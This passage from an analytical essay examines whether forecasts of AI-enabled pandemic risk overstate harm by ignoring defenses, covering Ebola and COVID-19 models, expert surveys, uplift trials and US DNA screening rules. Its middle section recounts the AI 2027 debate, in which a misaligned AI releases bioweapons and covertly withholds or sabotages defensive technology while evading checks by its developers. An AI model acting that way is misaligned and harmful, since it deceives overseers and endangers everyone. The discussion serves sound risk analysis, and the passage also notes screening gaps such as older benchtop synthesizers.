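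Other modelers besides the CDC's also forecast Ebola case numbers on the assumption of no further response. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* (Chretien, Riley and George, 2015) reviewed 66 studies and found 22 models that did so, 18 of which forecast too many cases. Errors grew by about 29% for each extra week of forecast. They were about 90% smaller in forecasts that restrained growth, for example with a term that made transmission decay over time.

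This last result weakens the argument that defenses are too unpredictable to include. The modelers who built slowing growth into their forecasts had to assume only that something would slow the epidemic, without knowing which treatment unit would open or which village would change its burial practices. A forecaster looking at 2030 could likewise allow for some progress in defenses without predicting each law and product.

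Forecasts that allow for a slowdown can also come out too low. *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase*, published in late 2014, used a curve that levels off and correctly found that exponential growth in Liberia had ended. It forecast that 0.1% to 0.12% of the population would be infected in total, but the final reported count was about 0.25% of Liberia's population, at least twice the forecast.

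### COVID-19 in 2020

*Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), usually called Report 9, projected COVID-19 deaths in Great Britain and the United States. A team at Imperial College London published it on March 16, 2020. Its best-known scenario assumes no control measures and no spontaneous change in behavior. Each infected person at first infects 2.4 others, the virus reaches 81% of the population, and about 0.9% of infected people die.

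| | Great Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| No measures, no change in behavior | 510,000 deaths | 2.2 million deaths |
| Mitigation: isolating the sick, quarantining their households, distancing by older people | About 250,000 | 1.1–1.2 million |
| Suppression: distancing by everyone plus other measures, on and off for two years | 5,600–120,000 | No figure |
| Recorded deaths | 128,500 by mid-July 2021; 226,000 in all (whole UK) | More than 1.1 million |

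The UK totals come from a report by the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK, *UK Covid inquiry says lockdown delay cost 23,000 lives* (2025). Unlike Report 9's figures, they include Northern Ireland, but its population is too small to matter much here.

As a prediction, the figure of 510,000 was too high by a factor of about four for the first 16 months, or a little over two for the whole pandemic to date. The US figure was about twice the recorded toll. But Ferguson and colleagues did not offer these numbers as predictions. They called the absence of any response unlikely and wrote that people would probably change their behavior even without government orders. The scenario also leaves out the extra deaths that would follow if hospitals were overwhelmed, so its figures may be too low for an epidemic with no response.

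Some readers immediately left out the condition that the figures were for an unmitigated epidemic. Healthcare Purchasing News, a US trade magazine, ran a headline saying the virus was "predicted" to infect 81% of Americans and cause 2.2 million deaths, although the article quoted the passage in which Ferguson and colleagues stated the condition.

Nobody can observe the unmitigated epidemic, so analysts can check the forecast of 510,000 deaths only against other models. A separate team at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) estimated 250,000 to 470,000 UK deaths. NIHR Imperial BRC's *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020) reports a later estimate from Imperial that lockdown had prevented 470,000 UK deaths by early May. This later estimate is limited as confirmation because any count of prevented deaths depends on a model of what would have happened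 otherwise.

The suppression scenarios, by contrast, assumed a strong British response and underestimated deaths. The actual toll passed their highest two-year projection within 16 months. In the model, distancing starts again automatically whenever new intensive-care cases reach a threshold. In practice, ministers had to decide each time, and the official inquiry found that they began late. Its chair, Heather Hallett, cited evidence that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July 2020, or 48% of those in the first wave, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*. A forecaster who assumed that Britain would carry out the best available policy on time would have made a larger proportional error than one who assumed mitigation.

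Report 9 may have been self-defeating, since it probably helped bring about the UK's lockdown. The lockdown began a week after the report was published, and Ferguson and colleagues wrote that their results had informed policy in the preceding weeks. Earlier in the year, though, alarming numbers had not been enough. Hallett, who chaired the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, called February 2020 "a lost month". The inquiry's *Module 2 Report* concluded that all four UK governments knew of a worst case in which up to 80% of the population would be infected, and still failed to take the necessary steps.

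A frightening baseline sometimes produces action and sometimes doesn't, which is relevant to the argument that analysts should leave out future defenses to keep up the pressure for building them. Aaron King, a University of Michigan researcher, told AP that people lose confidence in public health when dire predictions fail. Meltzer replied to such criticism, "I am not sorry." Neither man cited a measurement of how much the Ebola projection had reduced trust or how many lives it had saved, and there may not be one.

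### Defenses that existed on paper

Forecasters can also overestimate defenses. In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, working with the Economist Intelligence Unit, published the first Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States ranked first, with 83.5 points out of 100, and the United Kingdom second.

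COVID-19 arrived a few months later. The US death rate was several times that of Japan or South Korea, both of which had scored lower on the index. Much of the index measured whether a country had laboratories, plans and legal powers, and much less of it measured whether leaders would use them promptly or whether the public would cooperate. The United States scored poorly on access to health care, but this had little effect on its total score.

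The index may still have measured real differences in preparedness. Ledesma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality*, adjusted for countries' age structures and for deaths that official counts missed. After these adjustments, higher-scoring countries tended to have lower death rates, but the result did not hold with excess-death estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*.

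A forecaster who counts every planned stockpile and laboratory as a working defense will make the inflation ratio's denominator too small and the ratio too large. The US and British records in 2020 suggest that the discount for defenses people fail to use in time should be substantial, even for rich countries with good laboratories.

### Months of response and years of progress

All of these epidemics showed how people respond once an outbreak has begun, mostly with tools they already have, although COVID-19 vaccines were an important exception. A forecast for 2030 also has to account for how much the tools and institutions will have changed before an outbreak starts. The Ebola record is little help in predicting how quickly vaccine development or DNA sequencing will improve over five years. The climate dispute is more relevant because it was partly about long-run technical change, but progress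 in solar power is no guide to progress in vaccines.

Ebola is also easier to defend against than some other viruses. It spreads by close contact, so families and burial teams could do much to stop it without new technology. Chowell and colleagues note that pandemic influenza, which spreads through the air, grows almost exponentially. An engineered respiratory virus might leave communities much less time to adapt.

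The 22-fold Ebola overshoot and the twofold to fourfold COVID-19 overshoot therefore don't show how much forecasts of AI-enabled pandemics are inflated. The CDC's Ebola projection and Report 9's best-known COVID-19 scenario left out responses that people later made. Righetti's model already includes such responses, so dividing its 14,000 expected deaths by 22, or even by 2, based on these cases would count the same responses twice.

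## If AI strengthens attackers, does it strengthen defenders as much and as soon?

An AI system that could help someone make a pathogen could also help others design a vaccine or detect an outbreak. A forecast that assumes attackers have the AI of 2030 should therefore account for what the same AI would do for defenders. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticized a widely read scenario on this point in July 2025.

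### Buterin's objection to *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, is an imagined history of the following few years. In one of its endings, a fictional US company called OpenBrain builds AI far more capable than any human and wrongly believes that the AI shares the company's goals. In mid-2030 the AI releases biological weapons that spread unnoticed through almost the whole population and then kill most people within hours, and drones hunt down the survivors.

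In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) accepts the scenario's pace of AI progress for the sake of argument. The scenario's infographic shows cures for cancer and even aging by 2029, and nanobots as an emerging technology by 2030. Buterin argues that a society with such medicine should also be far better at stopping infections, yet the people in the scenario face the attack with roughly today's defenses. Buterin also expects defenders to install new equipment quickly, because if the strongest AI can cover forests with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then.

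Buterin thinks a biological war with such an AI would still be extremely dangerous, but doubts that the AI could kill everyone in a single strike. A good chance of partial failure might deter an AI that already held a powerful position. Even this limited conclusion depends on three conditions: many separate authorities must control physical security, the AI must be unable to hack all their defenses at once, and it must not persuade people that defenses are unnecessary.

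In the notation used earlier, the objection is that *AI 2027* describes something close to H(2030, 2025). This is a strong argument that the scenario is inconsistent, because it takes its premises from the scenario. For the same reason, it is little evidence about the real 2030. Someone who doubts that doctors will cure cancer by 2029 can't use it to show that real defenses will be strong in 2030. Buterin concedes that some of the proposed countermeasures may be unrealistic to deploy on a short timeline in today's world.

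### Could defenses cut transmission 10 to 20-fold?

Buterin estimates that measures already under development could together reduce the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 10 to 20. He attributes a factor of 4 to better air quality, 3 to instant testing that prompts infected people to quarantine, and 1.5 to stimulating the immune system in the airways, which multiply to 18.

The essay offers the three factors as illustrations and cites no study for any of them. Multiplying them assumes that each measure works equally well on whatever transmission the others leave. That is doubtful for air filtration and testing, since filters in schools and offices don't protect the family of someone who quarantines at home. Testing would cut transmission threefold only if people learned they were infected before passing the virus on, and then stayed away from others.

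Coverage matters even more. If each measure reaches only half of the transmission it is meant to prevent, and the gaps in the three measures' coverage are unrelated, better air cuts transmission 1.6-fold instead of fourfold. The total cut falls from 18-fold to about threefold, or to about sevenfold with 80% coverage.

Buterin says that the full reduction would stop even measles from spreading. Textbooks usually put the reproduction number of measles at 12 to 18 in a population without immunity. An 18-fold cut would bring that down to 1 or less, but a tenfold cut would leave it between 1.2 and 1.8, so measles would still spread. Most threats would be easier to stop than measles. Report 9 assumed a reproduction number of 2.4 for COVID-19 in early 2020, so even the threefold cut from half coverage would have been enough. The general idea therefore holds even if the reductions are much smaller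 than the essay claims, provided that people install and use the equipment.

### Who would build the defenses?

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* on the forum LessWrong, answered that the scenario is consistent. As Kokotajlo pictures it, the leading AI companies have absorbed, partnered with or crushed their competitors by 2028. Nearly all of the amazing technologies that appear come from AI systems that share the same hidden aims and would sabotage any defense that threatened their plans. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, similarly argued in the same discussion that if a defensive technology stood in the way of a takeover, the AIs could fail to invent it or produce a poor version.

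This answers the charge of inconsistency, since a society can have very advanced technology and still have weak defenses if it doesn't control the technology. But the answer depends on power being highly concentrated, and Kokotajlo recalled that the published scenario left that open.

Kokotajlo agreed that a rival company with a trustworthy AI could foil any particular attack, including a biological one. But the rival would probably be behind. AI improves so fast in the story that a six-month lead may be too large to overcome, and making an AI trustworthy might itself set a company back by more than three months.

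Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeover, replied that six months matters little when both broad physical infrastructure and an AI takeover take years. This supports Buterin's conclusion but is in tension with one of the premises. If filters and sensors take years to install, a defender can start six months late without losing much, but the work may not be finished by 2030. Slow construction would also hold back the attacker. Although a pathogen needs little infrastructure, an AI would need a lot if it intended to keep running after the people who operate its power stations were dead.

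Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagreed about whether an AI could withhold defenses without being caught. Davidson suggested asking the AI and a group of human experts separately for the 50 most promising defensive projects. If the experts found a great idea that the AI had left out, that would be some evidence that the AI was withholding defenses. Kokotajlo thought the AI could run plenty of visible defensive projects while neglecting the few that would stop it, and that employees would never agree on what the omission meant. Davidson conceded that a company was unlikely to check so carefully.

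Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, had not read Buterin's essay but doubted the general idea that defensive AI stays ahead. He asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. Even after COVID-19, governments had not shut down gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new abilities, let alone invested massively in fast defenses. These examples are anecdotes, but they are consistent with the US and British records in 2020.

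### When the attacker is a person

Much of this exchange does not apply to Righetti's model or to most other estimates of AI-enabled pandemic risk, because they are about people who use AI. A terrorist doesn't control the AI that vaccine companies use, so there is no reason to expect that AI to sabotage vaccines for the terrorist. The argument about a six-month lead also favors defenders in this case. Developers can give a new model to health agencies and drug companies before they sell it to the public, so defenders may have the better AI for some months. That head start helps only with defenses that people can build in months.

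Buterin's side of the argument is also weaker here. It relies on an AI powerful enough to transform the economy by 2030, but a small group might become dangerous with much weaker AI, while cancer is still common and most buildings still have their old ventilation. A forecaster who assumes some level of AI for attackers still has to assume it for defenders as well. Yudkowsky's doubt also still applies, because it concerns what people and governments do.

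### Does more technology favor attack or defense?

In 2025, Casey Aveggio and colleagues at the research organization RAND compared offense and defense in biology. According to Stephen Turner's summary in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025), they found five asymmetries, four of which favor the attacker. Pathogens multiply by themselves, while people have to develop, test and distribute vaccines. Attacks are cheap compared with defenses, which cost billions of dollars and need permanent upkeep. An attacker can choose one pathogen, place and time, but defenders have to prepare for more than 1,500 known human pathogens and countless possible variants. An attacker can fail repeatedly and try again, while a single failure of defense could be catastrophic. Defenders have the advantage in money, facilities and open access to science, but that advantage may shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper.

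The point about failure is somewhat overstated. Attackers who fail may be arrested, and a release that gets past one defense still has to get past the others. Even if attackers are ahead now, a static forecast can still be too high, as explained earlier.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, found that in simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, growing investment by both sides favors the attacker at first and the defender later. To see why, suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side has the same chance of finding any one of them, and the attacker can exploit only those the defender has missed. If both sides find 1% of the flaws, the attacker has about one to exploit on average. If both find half, the attacker has 25. If both find 99%, the attacker again has about one. Early on, most flaws the attacker finds are ones the defender has missed,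 but with enough investment the defender finds and fixes nearly every flaw.

Biology may not follow this pattern. A software company can copy a fix to every machine at almost no cost, but a health service has to make and deliver every dose of a vaccine. Evolution and engineering can also produce new pathogens, so the list of gaps is not fixed. However, epidemics have a threshold that works a little like the defender's late advantage. In the simplest epidemic model, a virus with a reproduction number of 2.4 eventually infects 88% of people (Report 9's more detailed model gave 81%). Cutting transmission by a quarter lowers this to 73%, cutting it by half lowers it to 31%, and cutting it by 60% stops the epidemic. Defenses against transmission may therefore look disappointing until they are close to that threshold.

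*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026), a forum essay, similarly expects risk to rise before it falls, but for a different reason. It addresses people who want to build superintelligence quickly to protect humanity from engineered plagues. The essay argues that the risk of extinction from a pathogen is about zero today because nobody knows how to make one that would kill everyone. Scientific progress will eventually raise that risk, it argues, whether progress favors attackers or defenders overall. If AI compresses a century of biology into ten years, the danger will arrive by 2036 and governments will have less time to prepare, even if no AI model ever helps an attacker directly.

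One commenter objected that this assumes AI speeds up biology but not the systems for managing it, which is the static-defense assumption again. Another suggested steering AI toward monitoring and defense, which might gain a lot of time. A third pointed to Mythos, an Anthropic model that can exploit and repair software flaws, as a case where a short head start lets defenders make repairs first. A fourth thought defense should win in software but saw no assurance that it would in biology.

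If the risk of extinction really starts at zero, the claim that AI raises it above zero is hard to dispute. But the risk of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 is already above zero, so the total risk depends on how fast attackers and defenders each improve.

If defenses improve later than attacks, the future can be more dangerous than the present but less dangerous than a static forecast predicts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI helps attackers enough to double expected harm every year for five years, then gives them no further help. AI helps defenders just as much, but three years later.

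| Year | Attackers' gain | Defenders' gain | Harm (year 0 = 1) | Harm with defenses fixed | Inflation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 4 |
| 8 | 32 | 32 | 1 | 32 | 32 |

The static forecast is exactly right for the first three years. In year 5 it is four times too high, even though the world is eight times as dangerous as at the start. How long the forecast runs relative to the delay therefore matters as much as how much defenders eventually gain. Defenders may never catch up. If attackers kept doubling harm every year and the delay stayed at three years, harm would remain at eight times its starting level.

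### Why defenses take longer

Much of the delay in defense comes after a new vaccine or drug is invented. It has to go through trials, regulators have to approve it, factories have to make it, and health workers have to get it to people. An attacker doesn't need any of these steps, and a contagious pathogen multiplies and spreads on its own.

AI helps most with design, which is only part of developing a drug or vaccine. If designing a drug takes two years and everything else takes eight, AI that makes design ten times faster shortens the project from 10 years to 8.2. In an emergency, governments can run some steps in parallel, so whether a vaccine could arrive within 100 days depends heavily on the steps other than design.

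Laboratory work slows both attackers and defenders. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents records of real drug discovery and genomics projects and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best two met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. LabBench is a small company's own test, with 20 tasks and one attempt at each.

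Automation may reduce the need for skilled laboratory workers. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn plain-language requests into molecular biology experiments. People still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and fixed some equipment failures, and the work doesn't show that novices could use such a laboratory to do anything dangerous. Attackers and defenders would both gain from relying less on skilled workers, but defenders would still have to test countermeasures in trials, manufacture them and deliver them through clinics.

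Other defenses don't depend on new inventions. David Manheim, who founded a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, says in the Transformer article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that most of what should be done to reduce biological risk has nothing to do with AI. For example, better AI won't get air filters into a school sooner if the school can't afford them. The essay *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* goes further and argues that people worried about catastrophic risks put too much weight on defensive technology and too little on institutions that investigate and stop threats.

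Attackers can also adapt. If they learn that one defense works well, some will look for a weaker point, so a measure may stop a smaller share of attacks later than it did when it was new. General measures such as cleaner air and isolation should lose less of their effectiveness this way than measures that depend on identifying a particular threat. Defenders adapt as well. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance* compares them with buyers of oil, who switch to substitutes when its price doubles instead of paying twice as much for the same amount. During an outbreak, the substitute for a missing vaccine may be staying at home, which limits deaths but causes great hardship.

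### What trials show about attackers

The best evidence on novices in the laboratory comes from the trial of 153 people mentioned earlier, which the nonprofit Active Site ran from June to August 2025. Participants spent eight weeks on tasks that model parts of the work of making a virus. Half had only the internet, and half also had leading AI models with some safety filters turned off. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that four of the 77 people with AI finished all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

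Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, had based the first AI scenario on a trial in which AI raises the success rate by 10 percentage points. In this trial, the AI group's rate was 1.4 points lower. The mid-2025 models therefore showed no sign of the ability the scenario assumes, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

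Other results from the trial favored AI. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, with the clearest gap in growing cells (69% against 55%). At almost every intermediate step, a larger share of people with AI than without it got that far. Across all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The tasks were separate and partly simplified, and participants had a fully equipped laboratory, so none of these rates is the chance that a novice could make a virus unaided.

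Hong and colleagues report that forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute had predicted much higher success rates, 12% without AI and 27% with it.

For computer-based work, by contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. That is a large relative gain, but even with AI the novices got most answers wrong.

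Both studies may understate what AI can do. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the transcripts and notebooks from the laboratory trial. For one task, the original analysis implied that 56 people with AI got through the planning stage but only 12 of them then succeeded at the bench. The notebooks showed that only 29 had a workable plan, so as many as 41% of those who could have succeeded did. Bad advice from AI was part of the problem, and 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. A new trial could therefore find more uplift, but the reanalysis doesn't measure how much.

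Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) also found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that recent models had improved mainly on difficult tasks that may matter for real-world risk. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training in biology may benefit more from AI than novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Most of the experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices.

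### What AI has done for defenders

There is less evidence on the defensive side. No trial seems to have compared how quickly teams with and without AI produce a usable vaccine, treatment or test. Most published results concern design. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that researchers used an AI tool to design proteins that bind to their targets about as tightly as antibody drugs do. Some treatments require tight binding, but a protein that binds tightly may still be unsafe, hard to manufacture or ineffective in patients. The experts NTI consulted described the period as one of refinement, not fundamental change.

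AI models also do poorly on some of the questions that matter most in a new outbreak. According to NTI, large biological models still do poorly at predicting the effects of viral mutations and handling cases unlike their training data. *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (Feldman and Feldman, 2025) tested three AI tools that predict whether proteins interact, and all of them missed many well-documented interactions between viruses and human cells. That weakens the case for relying on such tools to detect dangerous designs. Feldman and Feldman conclude that governments should invest in ways to design, test and make countermeasures faster after a threat appears.

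So far, AI has helped both sides more with computational work than with laboratory work, and there is little basis for assuming that it will make countermeasures much faster by, say, 2028. That assumption is more reasonable in a forecast for the mid-2030s, but the gains may not be in the areas that matter for pandemic defense. Feldman and Feldman point out that most investment in AI drug design comes from companies that work on common diseases with paying customers, which leaves little work on the rare or engineered pathogens that matter most for biodefense.

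## How far could synthesis screening and AI safeguards cut the chance of an attack?

Synthesis screening and AI safeguards, the two defenses that act before a release, don't need clinical trials or factories, so companies and governments could in principle improve them faster than vaccines. The Forecasting Research Institute's July 2025 survey on LLM-enabled biorisk gives a direct estimate of what the two could achieve together.

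### The survey's questions and answers

The 46 experts included faculty from top-ranked molecular biology laboratories, researchers at think tanks, and people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity. More than half had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The experts and 22 superforecasters answered between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME.

Each respondent estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then gave new estimates for 13 scenarios in which tests in early 2026 showed that AI had some stated capability. For some of these scenarios they also estimated the risk with safeguards in place. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians for the experts:

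| Scenario | Yearly risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesize influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with AI safeguards and mandatory screening | 0.4% |
| AI enables 10% of non-experts to do so, with both measures | Close to baseline |

The AI safeguards in the survey would require the most capable models to be closed-weight, meaning that developers keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private. Developers would also have to protect their models against jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safety rules. Under mandatory screening, major economies would require sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to check both orders and customers.

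Synthesis screening and AI safeguards together cut the median estimate by about two thirds, from 1.25% to 0.4%. That removes almost 90% of the increase that AI caused, which was from 0.3% to 1.25%. The 0.4% is comparable with the 1.25%, not with the 1.5% that appears a few lines away from it in the study's abstract, which belongs to a different scenario.

Both measures would do little about some of the baseline risk. In a later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute defined "human-caused" to include laboratory accidents as well as attacks. If the experts in the first survey understood the term the same way, part of the 0.3% comes from accidents at laboratories that would pass any customer check.

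In the table, the scenario in which AI matches virologists on a test has a higher median than the one in which half of all non-experts could make influenza virus. This is odd, because matching virologists on a test is a much weaker condition. If half of all non-experts could make the virus, AI would have removed most of the laboratory barrier, whereas good advice is only one of the things a novice needs. The difference may be noise, or respondents may have assumed that an AI able to pass the test could do many other things too. Either way, small differences between these medians don't mean much.

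### The virology test

The test in the second row is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, compared AI models with five teams of virologists. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had matched the best team, which most respondents had expected to happen only after 2030. AI had probably also reached another capability in the survey, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

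The risk is not necessarily 1.5% now, even though the condition for that forecast, taken literally, was met before the study came out. Respondents who expected AI to pass the test in the 2030s were probably picturing the AI of the 2030s, with many other abilities. When a model passed in 2025, it showed that AI was improving faster than they expected, but also that the test was easier for AI than they thought.

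A later survey supports this more cautious reading. After August 2025, when o3's result had been public for months, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the risk in 2028. The question was slightly broader because it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, yet the median was still 0.3%. The two medians are only roughly comparable, because the surveys drew on superforecasters and on experts in biology and biosecurity in different proportions, but a fivefold rise should still have been visible.

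The same people then learned the result of the Active Site trial, in which novices with AI did no better at completing the core laboratory tasks than novices without it. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median forecast fell to 0.2%. The trial used models from the same period as o3, which suggests that a model can do well on a troubleshooting test without being able to help novices complete the laboratory work.

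Respondents gave a median of 1.3% for a scenario in which the trial was repeated and half of the participants succeeded. This is very close to the 1.25% in the first survey for a scenario in which AI let half of non-experts synthesize influenza. Forecasters in both surveys therefore seem to agree roughly on how dangerous widespread laboratory skill would be. They disagree, or have changed their minds, about how much they can infer about that skill from a test score.

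The forecasters also expected such skill to spread slowly. Their median forecast was that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat of the trial, and 11% in 2030. Forecasters had overestimated novices in the first trial but underestimated AI on the virology test, so it is hard to say whether these numbers are too high or too low.

### The fivefold rise in the press

TIME had the study before its release and ran a story headlined "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". The story opens by saying that recent developments could mean human-caused pandemics are five times more likely than a year earlier. TIME presented a conditional forecast for 2028 as a statement about the present, and treated the virology test as the whole condition.

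The full story gives a fair account. Near the end, it reports the 0.4% and the safeguards that figure depends on. It also gives reasons for doubt, including the difficulty of forecasting rare events and the respondents' poor record of predicting AI progress.

TIME's newsletter *In the Loop*, which appeared the same day, gives the 0.3%, the 1.5% and the news that AI had passed the test, then links to the full story. It leaves out the mitigated figure of 0.4% and doesn't mention any safeguards. Two items from one magazine can't show how the press as a whole treated the study, but they do show how easily a short summary can leave out the mitigated figure.

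Forecasters who know only about the fivefold rise also miss the survey's more useful finding for studying the static-defense assumption. The experts thought two specific defenses could offset most of the added risk. The fivefold rise reflects only the experts' view of attackers.

### How much weight the 0.4% can bear

The drop from 1.25% to 0.4% summarizes respondents' opinions and doesn't measure how many attempts screening or safeguards would stop. Many respondents knew the subject well, but most were off by at least five years in predicting when AI would match the virologists, and they could be as wrong about defenses.

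The experts also disagreed widely. In the later survey, the middle half of the baseline answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. When answers vary this much, comparing two medians can mislead. Suppose three experts put the risk with AI at 0.5%, 1.25% and 5%, and the risk with safeguards added at 0.45%, 0.3% and 0.4% respectively. The median falls from 1.25% to 0.4%, a cut of 68%, just as in the survey. But the individual experts expect cuts of 10%, 76% and 92%, and the average risk falls by 83%. The published medians are therefore consistent with very different views about how well the measures work.

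The 1.25% may also include some defensive progress, because some respondents may have thought there was a fair chance of mandatory screening by 2028 anyway. Suppose a respondent gives 1.25% while assuming a 30% chance that both measures will be in place, and thinks the risk would then be 0.4%. Their estimate of the risk without the measures must be about 1.6%, since 0.3 × 0.4% plus 0.7 × 1.6% is roughly 1.25%. The measures would then cut the risk fourfold rather than threefold. The 1.25% is therefore not a clean static-defense figure, and if anything the survey understates how much the two measures would reduce the risk.

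The 0.4% figure comes from scenarios about non-experts, so it shouldn't be applied to a forecast in which specialists account for most of the risk. A trained virologist needs less help from AI, so safeguards on AI models would matter less. A virologist employed at a real laboratory may also look like a legitimate customer to DNA synthesis companies.

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary names only two mitigations, AI safeguards and synthesis screening. It gives no forecast conditional on better surveillance, faster vaccines or cleaner indoor air. These would have affected the answers, because the question counted only epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths and a quick response could keep some outbreaks below that number. The survey can therefore help estimate S in the product of risks, but not how much the later defenses would add.

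### How screening works

A seller needs to screen both the requested sequence and the customer. Software compares the sequence with a database of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If it finds a match, a person usually reviews it, because many such sequences have harmless uses. The seller also checks the customer, because a vaccine laboratory at a known university may have a good reason to order something that would be alarming in an order from a stranger.

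*Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR), describes US government guidance under which sellers should verify that each recipient of a sequence of concern is legitimate and keep records of the transfer. Makers of benchtop synthesizers, which let a laboratory print its own DNA, should also verify their customers, and the machines should check each sequence before making it.

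Besides preventing an attempt, screening may have two benefits that a detection rate doesn't measure. A refused order may lead the police to someone who would otherwise have gone unnoticed, and the fear of this may deter people from trying.

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces synthesis screening to 2002, when scientists first synthesized a virus chemically. Private groups developed screening software for voluntary use in the mid-2000s, and the government followed with guidance. The paper describes this history as a series of reactive steps. For most of this history, companies that did not screen broke no rules and saved money.

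### The rules in late 2026

In April 2024, the White House released a framework that made screening a condition of federal research money, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. Scientists with federal life sciences grants were to buy synthetic DNA only from sellers that followed the framework. In May 2025, an executive order told agencies to revise or replace it. The replacement came out on November 5, 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline.

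The experts in the 2025 survey answered before the executive order. Any who expected the 2024 framework to be working smoothly by 2026 were wrong, for reasons unrelated to AI systems or attackers.

The new policy is considerably stricter than the 2024 framework, under which suppliers largely vouched for themselves. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new policy's main requirements. Grantees must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test software and suppliers itself.

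New benchtop machines must not run any job that verified software hasn't authorized, except for limited offline use under set conditions. A researcher who violates the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and the violation can count against their whole institution.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027, so it should matter for a forecast about 2028. But it covers only people who take federal research money, not privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. This is a serious gap, since someone planning an attack doesn't need a federal grant. The policy could still stop such a person indirectly if suppliers that have installed verified software use it for all their customers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative thinks some may, but nothing requires them to, and suppliers with only private customers have little reason to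 pay for the software.

Outside experts gave the policy a qualified welcome. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report that draws on coverage in *Science*, says Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much work in so little time. Esvelt thought the policy would make misuse harder but found some of its key wording vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that it applies to new benchtop machines, while many older ones are already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace the older machines but doesn't require it.

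Even a well-enforced rule would take years to reach all the equipment in use. It could also disappear before then, because the White House made this policy without Congress and a later administration can revise it. Forecasters can reasonably assume that the policy will exist in 2028, but for 2030 they have to allow for changes under a new president from January 2029.

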